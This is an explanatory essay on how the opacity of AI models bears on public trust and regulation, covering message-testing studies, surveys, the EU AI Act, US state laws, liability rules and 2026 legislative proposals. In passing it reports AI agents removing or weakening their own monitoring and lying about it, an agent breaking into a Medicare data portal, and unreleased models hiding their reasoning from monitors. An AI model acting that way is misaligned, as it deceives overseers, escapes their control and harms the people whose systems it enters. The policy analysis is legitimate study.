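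Lower acceptance has different consequences for vaccines and language models. When a vaccine's benefits greatly outweigh its risks, authorities have to weigh the harm of putting people off with a candid message against the gain in trust. Some people, however, rely on language models for things the models do badly, and it would be better if they relied on them less. Admitting that nobody understands these models would be most useful if it led people to check the answers that are likely to be wrong and keep accepting the others, but the admission doesn't help them identify which answers to check.

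### Messages that frighten and messages that persuade

Campaigners for stricter AI rules have tested which messages work, mostly using claims about AI's dangers. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

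Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about the risk that AI destroys humanity came last overall and did badly in nearly every group. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond better to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

Those explanations are plausible, but the test did not examine them. It also only ranked the messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may have had some effect. With just three messages on each theme, one clumsy sentence can lower a theme's score. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did much worse than the other two.

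A long discussion may change people's views when a single sentence cannot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if companies developed advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The change was larger among those who had known less about the subject. The respondents had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group that heard something else, so the result is weak evidence of how the wider public would react.

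Engagious, an American consultancy, came closer to testing the public statements of AI developers. In July and August 2026 it ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script about the dangers of AI. The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

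In August, Engagious replaced the company heads with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

The finding makes sense, because a warning from a company head depends on how persuasive that person is, and listeners may suspect a motive, while an account of something that has already happened doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the future. But focus groups are a weak basis for comparing the two. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants and did not randomly assign people to the scripts. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that some of the dangers sound like science fiction. The July warnings were also about what AI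 might do, which is different from admitting that nobody understands how it works.

### Testing the admission itself

None of these studies compares people who have heard a developer admit ignorance with otherwise similar people who have not. An experiment could do this fairly easily. Everyone would read about the same invented company and AI model, with the same test results showing that it answers 94 per cent of questions correctly. Researchers would then assign participants at random to one of five versions:

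- The description ends there.
- The company adds that it cannot explain why the model gives a particular answer.
- An independent scientist says this about the company's model, and the company says nothing.
- The company says that it understands the model well.
- The company makes the admission and adds that on unfamiliar kinds of questions the model's accuracy falls to between 80 and 88 per cent.

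Comparing the company's admission with the scientist's statement would separate the effect of the news from any credit the company gets for being candid. The version with the extra numbers would test whether the results on statistics apply to AI. Because the numbers are also bad news about the model, a careful researcher would add a sixth group that reads them without the admission.

Before the experiment, researchers should ask participants whether they think AI companies understand their models. People who already assume that nobody understands the models would learn nothing from being told so, while people who assume the companies do might react strongly. Afterwards, researchers should ask separately about trust in the model's answers and trust in the company, and about specific uses, such as drafting a letter or interpreting a symptom.

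In an experiment, one group could read a company's admission that it does not understand its model, and another could read that it does. Participants could then earn money by answering questions with the model's help, choosing each time whether to accept its answer. Researchers would know which answers were wrong, so they could see whether the admission made people reject more of the wrong answers or just more answers overall. A few weeks later, half of each group could read that the model had failed unexpectedly. If candour protects a company's reputation, people in the first group who read about the failure should lose less trust in the company than those in the second.

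The sample would have to be large. Each group needs about 15.7/d² people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the admission reduced trust in the company by 0.21 standard deviations, as uncertain wording reduced trust in the source of a statistic, each group would need about 360 people. An effect of 0.1 would require about 1,570 people per group, or about 9,400 across six groups, fewer than Petersen's team recruited.

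### What surveys say about trust and rules

Surveys can show how many people trust AI, but not why. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) notes that researchers have neglected how the risks people see in AI relate to their trust in the technology, its makers and its regulators. Survey questions also vary too much to show a trend across different surveys.

When KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems and 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans in August 2024, 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. When Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European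 countries in June 2025, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about what kind of AI regulation they want. The survey ran in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face incident. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries.

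Participants also chose between pairs of invented proposals, whose features the researchers had combined at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Participants chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56 per cent of the time against 44). Their preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

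The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was so small that it could have been due to chance. Other preferences varied more. Brazilians slightly favoured letting technology companies regulate themselves. Chinese participants favoured national over international rules, and Americans had no clear preference between the two.

People who trusted technology companies were about as likely to support regulation as people who did not, and trust in government made no clear difference either. People can evidently trust a company and still want it regulated, as most airline passengers presumably do. Political ideology was also unrelated to support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), however, found that in a German survey from June 2023, support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leanings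 and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how predictable they thought AI's consequences for society were. Those who thought them unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety. This is some evidence that not knowing what AI will do makes people want more protection from it. But the question was about AI's effects, which people can find unpredictable without having a view on whether engineers understand neural networks. General anxiety about AI could also lead people to give both answers.

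Highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, the group most lawmakers come from, put less weight on safety than everyone else did. But they were more in favour of giving authority to governments instead of technology companies.

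## How lawmakers have used the lack of understanding

European lawmakers worried about the opacity of learned systems before the heads of AI companies said much about it in public. In April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Commission proposed what became the EU's AI Act. One reason the Commission gave was "the opacity that may make certain AI systems incomprehensible" to people. The final version, from 2024, is milder and refers to "concerns related to opacity and complexity". Both phrases come from the recitals, where EU lawmakers explain their reasons.

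The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It says that the abilities of the most advanced models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and treats this as one source of danger.

### Reasons and coincidences

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has used the companies' admissions most directly. On 3 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that surpasses human abilities) and to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he argued that company leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology", and that letting them make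 it more advanced was therefore irresponsible.

Sen. Bernie Sanders had not used this argument six months earlier. His office's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to halt the building of AI data centres, opens with warnings from company heads and scientists about lost jobs, surveillance and human extinction, but in these warnings nobody admits to not understanding the technology. The bill quotes at length from the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training, but leaves out the letter's complaint about "digital minds" that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control".

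Lack of understanding is one motive for the superintelligence bill, but the bill would ban systems based on what they can do. The sponsors' press release, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence by abilities such as outperforming people in most fields or overthrowing the government. A system this capable would be illegal even if scientists fully understood how it worked. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

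Other rules followed well-known admissions but were not responses to them. California passed SB 53, its law on the most advanced models, in September 2025, five months after Amodei called the lack of understanding unprecedented. Lawmakers drew on a report that the governor had commissioned from academics, who complained of "systemic opacity" in the AI industry. The academics meant that companies publish too little, which is the kind of opacity Burrell attributed to secrecy.

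Timing can mislead even more when events are close together. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that the next day California enacted the first state rules for independent auditors of AI. The legislature had already passed the bill when Coxon spoke.

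### A right to an explanation

The AI Act responds to opacity by requiring explanations. Under Article 13, makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, must design them to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. Article 86 gives applicants who suffer a serious adverse effect from a decision the right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

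The Act separates specified from learned systems much as engineers do. One recital excludes software that follows rules written only by people. The three-line loan program would therefore fall outside the Act. A decision tree learned from data on past loans would probably fall within it, even though people can read both.

It is unclear how much a bank with an opaque network would have to explain. It could say that the network's score counted for half of the decision and that the applicant fell below the cut-off, without explaining how the network produced the score. The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance in February 2025, in a data protection case about an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would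 have changed if the data about her had been different.

A bank can do this with any network. It raises the income in an application from €2,000 a month to €2,300, runs the network again, and finds that the refusal becomes an approval. The applicant learns something useful, as the citizens' jurors in Manchester and Coventry wanted, and nobody has to interpret the network's weights. But many different changes might have reversed the decision, and the bank chooses which to mention.

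The EU has postponed Article 13 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The postponement did not cover Article 86, which formally took effect in August 2026. However, the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it yet.

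### Reporting what went wrong

American states have mostly asked developers for disclosure instead. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Article 55 of the AI Act also imposes a reporting duty on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

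| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

A company can obey these laws without understanding its model, because it only has to notice what the model did. The definitions of an incident matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 covers loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured,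 or more than $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor in October and denied it seems to fit the description of deception, but one false statement about a piece of internal software may not meet the standard for risk.

The European duty has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on the definition of "serious incident", whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

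### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

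If the effects were minor, they do not explain the strength of the reaction. Some of the anger was surely about the intrusion itself, which would have been unacceptable even from a human hacker whose motives everyone understood. The delay was a separate grievance, because officials did not know about the breach for about three months and so could not investigate it. Better interpretability would not have solved that problem, which arose because OpenAI had not told them.

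Public anger at a technology company can therefore have little to do with opacity. Cruise found and fixed the fault in its driverless car within weeks, but still lost its California permits because of what it had failed to tell officials. In October, by contrast, OpenAI disclosed within about two and a half weeks that agents had weakened their monitoring, and said it lacked a satisfying explanation. Because OpenAI reported the problem, anyone who objects is objecting to the company's lack of understanding.

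Most complaints in Congress in September 2026 were that companies disclosed too little. Ten members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident because Americans "deserve to know the details". In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups complained that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments (ARI, 2026). Mandatory audits could supply much of that insight without making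 the models any less opaque.

The new reporting laws might not have helped Australia, though. The breach apparently injured nobody, so it would probably fall outside SB 53, and reports under that law go to California. OpenAI has not said whether it told the European AI Office about the breach.

### Presuming a defect

Someone injured by a product normally has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. With a learned system, this could require explaining a neural network to a judge. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, the lack of an explanation can count against the defendant instead of the claimant. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that what they allege is likely but faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity" in proving it.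 One recital gives the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system".

Suppose that an insulin pump uses a learned program to set doses, and it gives a patient ten times the usual amount. If the patient sues, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over its records. If these show the overdose but not the reason for it, and nothing else seems to have gone wrong, the court can presume that the pump was defective. The manufacturer then has to rebut that presumption. It may be no more able than the patient to explain the program, but it can present test results or evidence that someone had tampered with the pump.

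The 1838 steamboat law did much the same when it treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The European version is narrower in one way, because the claimant must still show that a defect is likely, however opaque the product is. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone wrongly refused a bank loan. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into their own laws.

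The directive makes opacity more expensive for companies but does not require them to make their systems explainable. Each company can decide whether to pay for interpretability, more testing, better records or insurance.

### Testing before release

The Trump administration has responded mainly with testing, which is officially voluntary. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, it asks companies to submit their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on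 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

In October an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The argument for this description is that a company has a strong reason to ask permission if the government can shut off its product at short notice. The argument against it is that no statute makes it an offence to release a model without asking, and that two interventions in one summer are not a general system. The description would be easier to judge if a company released a powerful model without submitting it and the government had to decide how to respond.

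The secrecy of the process makes the dispute harder to settle. The administration met its August deadline for setting up the framework but did not publish its contents or say when companies would start using it. Five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box U.S. Government process", borrowing a term usually used for the models. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train a model to pass them, but that does not justify hiding who has to take the tests and what happens to a model that fails. A company developing a drug, by contrast, knows roughly what evidence the FDA will want before it starts a trial.

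Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed a compulsory version in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy before release, and hand over its weights, code and training data on request. This would end the secrecy, but officials would find the weights as hard to interpret as the developers do, so the bill relies on tests.

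### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman agreed within hours. At the end of the month the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each asked for more.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* sets them out:

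- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access that employees have.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before making models more capable.

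Amodei gives opacity as one reason among several. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". Yet he writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The objection has some force, because it is hard to know how small a risk is when nobody can explain the system that creates it. Waiting 60 to 90 days would allow more tests, but interpretability researchers do not expect to explain a whole model in that time.

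Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had already given to members of Congress. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could act to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This standard is hard to meet for a system that nobody can explain, because the department would have to predict a particular kind of disaster. None of the incidents that AI companies had disclosed came close to causing that much harm.

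OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman warn that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They are worried about an AI whose plans people could not follow even if it explained them. Today's models are opaque for a different reason, which is that nobody can interpret their weights. Better interpretability might solve that problem and still leave people unable to follow a far more capable AI's plans.

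Such limits also need a measure of ability. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, but perplexity is an average, so a model could stay within the limit and still become much better at something dangerous.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his main argument, that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments but small ones cannot. For example, compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 4 per cent for one earning $500 million.

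The argument is less convincing when applied to Anthropic's own framework. According to Baker Botts, it would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A start-up would have no compliance costs. The argument still partly applies, because the rules would weigh most heavily on companies just above the threshold, which are the most likely to catch up with Anthropic. Sacks is also concerned about the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Exempting these models would address his concern, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

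Sacks had made a different argument in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since they were the frontier and did not need anyone's permission. Anthropic has partly done so by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei replies that only a law can make every company comply. This matters if others are close behind, and he says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

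Sacks added that the companies already face huge claims for damages if their products enable a serious cyberattack. Liability does give a company a reason to be careful without requiring any official to understand its model. But an injured person has to win a case first, and American courts have no general equivalent of the new European presumption. Damages also come after the harm, and many steamboat owners could not pay them. Losses from the worst accidents that Amodei describes might exceed what any company is worth.

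He also complains that METR, the organisation that reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, is "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. In 1838, Congress barred steamboat inspectors from having a stake in the boiler trade. A law that gives private evaluators an official role could include a similar rule to address this complaint.

Amodei and Altman have commercial interests. *'Beyond our control'*, in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public two weeks before the essay. Lawmakers can still judge each provision by whether it would reduce the danger and whom it would burden most. Embedded evaluators do well on this test because they would burden the companies that proposed them. A clause in Anthropic's draft that would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting does less well, because it would mostly relieve those companies of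 duties.

### Too little understood to allow, or to regulate

Sanders argues that the government should stop the companies because they do not understand their AI systems. Lack of understanding alone does not justify this, since the same reasoning would have kept anaesthetics, whose workings were also poorly understood, off the market for most of two centuries. His conclusion follows only if there is also no other evidence that the danger is acceptable. A large trial provides such evidence for a network that reads mammograms, but there is much less for a general-purpose agent, because developers cannot list the situations it will encounter.

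With that premise, the argument supports restricting a system to uses backed by good evidence, as the draft aviation standard does, and lifting the restriction as evidence grows. It gives some support to a temporary pause on the most capable systems. It does not support a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the lack of understanding may not be permanent. To justify such a ban, Sanders and Casar need the separate argument that people could not control a superintelligent system even if they understood how it worked.

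Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same admission. An essay in Lawfare notes that Amodei describes AI as complex, changing and impossible to understand entirely, and says that legislators should "match his humility". It warns that definitions written today may not fit future models. For example, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill fixes a threshold of 10^26 operations that only Congress could change, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing.

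*Be It Enacted*, a proposal published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in October 2025, would bar states from passing several kinds of AI law for a three-year "learning period", because people have not yet agreed on what AI is or what they want it to become. During that period, large developers would have to publish how they test for and manage risks, and courts would handle harm under existing law.

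Suppose a rule costs companies $1 billion a year and would prevent an accident costing $100 billion. Lawmakers think the chance of the accident is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year. On average, the rule then prevents $2.55 billion of losses a year, so it is worth having without waiting to find out which figure is right.

Now suppose research will settle the question within a year. If Congress can repeal the rule as soon as the danger turns out to be small, it should pass the rule at once, for an average gain of $1.55 billion in the first year. If the rule would stay in force regardless, it has an even chance of wasting $0.9 billion in every later year. After about three and a half of those years, the expected waste exceeds the first year's gain, and waiting would have been better. The case for waiting therefore depends on how hard the rule is to undo, and lawmakers can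 make it easier to undo by giving it an expiry date.

The argument that it is too early to regulate also depends on lawmakers learning something in the meantime. Two leading interpretability teams have set aside the goal of a complete explanation, so a legislature that waits for one may wait indefinitely. Lawmakers could learn more from incident reports and independent tests, but companies may not provide these unless a law requires them. The argument is therefore reasonable against detailed rules on how to build a model, but weak against disclosure rules. Congress required pressure tests for steamboat boilers in 1852 without an agreed theory of why boilers exploded.

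AI also changes a lot in three years. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By then he thought that policies that only kept options open or gave the government more insight were no longer enough.

### Congress after the November reports

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' most powerful unreleased models could not be released safely. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic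 said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Several members of Congress responded within days. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes three Democratic senators. Mark Kelly compared AI with nuclear weapons and called for independent examiners inside the companies, much as Amodei did a few days later. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year, and Chris Van Hollen said that Congress must act. Sanders repeated his call for a pause, and Casar wanted Americans to hear directly from the worried employees.

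The reports were largely about opacity, but these politicians mostly talked about danger and control. Sanders had cited the companies' failure to understand their technology in September, then their employees' fear that it could soon escape their control in November. Fear may be more persuasive in politics, but it is harder to check. Outsiders can examine the state of interpretability research, but they cannot test anonymous employees' claims about an unreleased model.

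The lawmakers Mills quotes were all Democrats, except Sanders, an independent who usually votes with them. Some Republicans, including Hawley and Senator Ted Cruz, had also joined the September alarm. But the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had warned that an emergency session on AI would make the US lose the race to China. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

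No major federal law had followed by early December. The main bipartisan bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent review. It would also replace the frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

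*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that many have promised to investigate AI companies. A majority in either chamber can issue subpoenas, so Democrats will be able to demand the companies' incident records in the next Congress. Passing new laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump.
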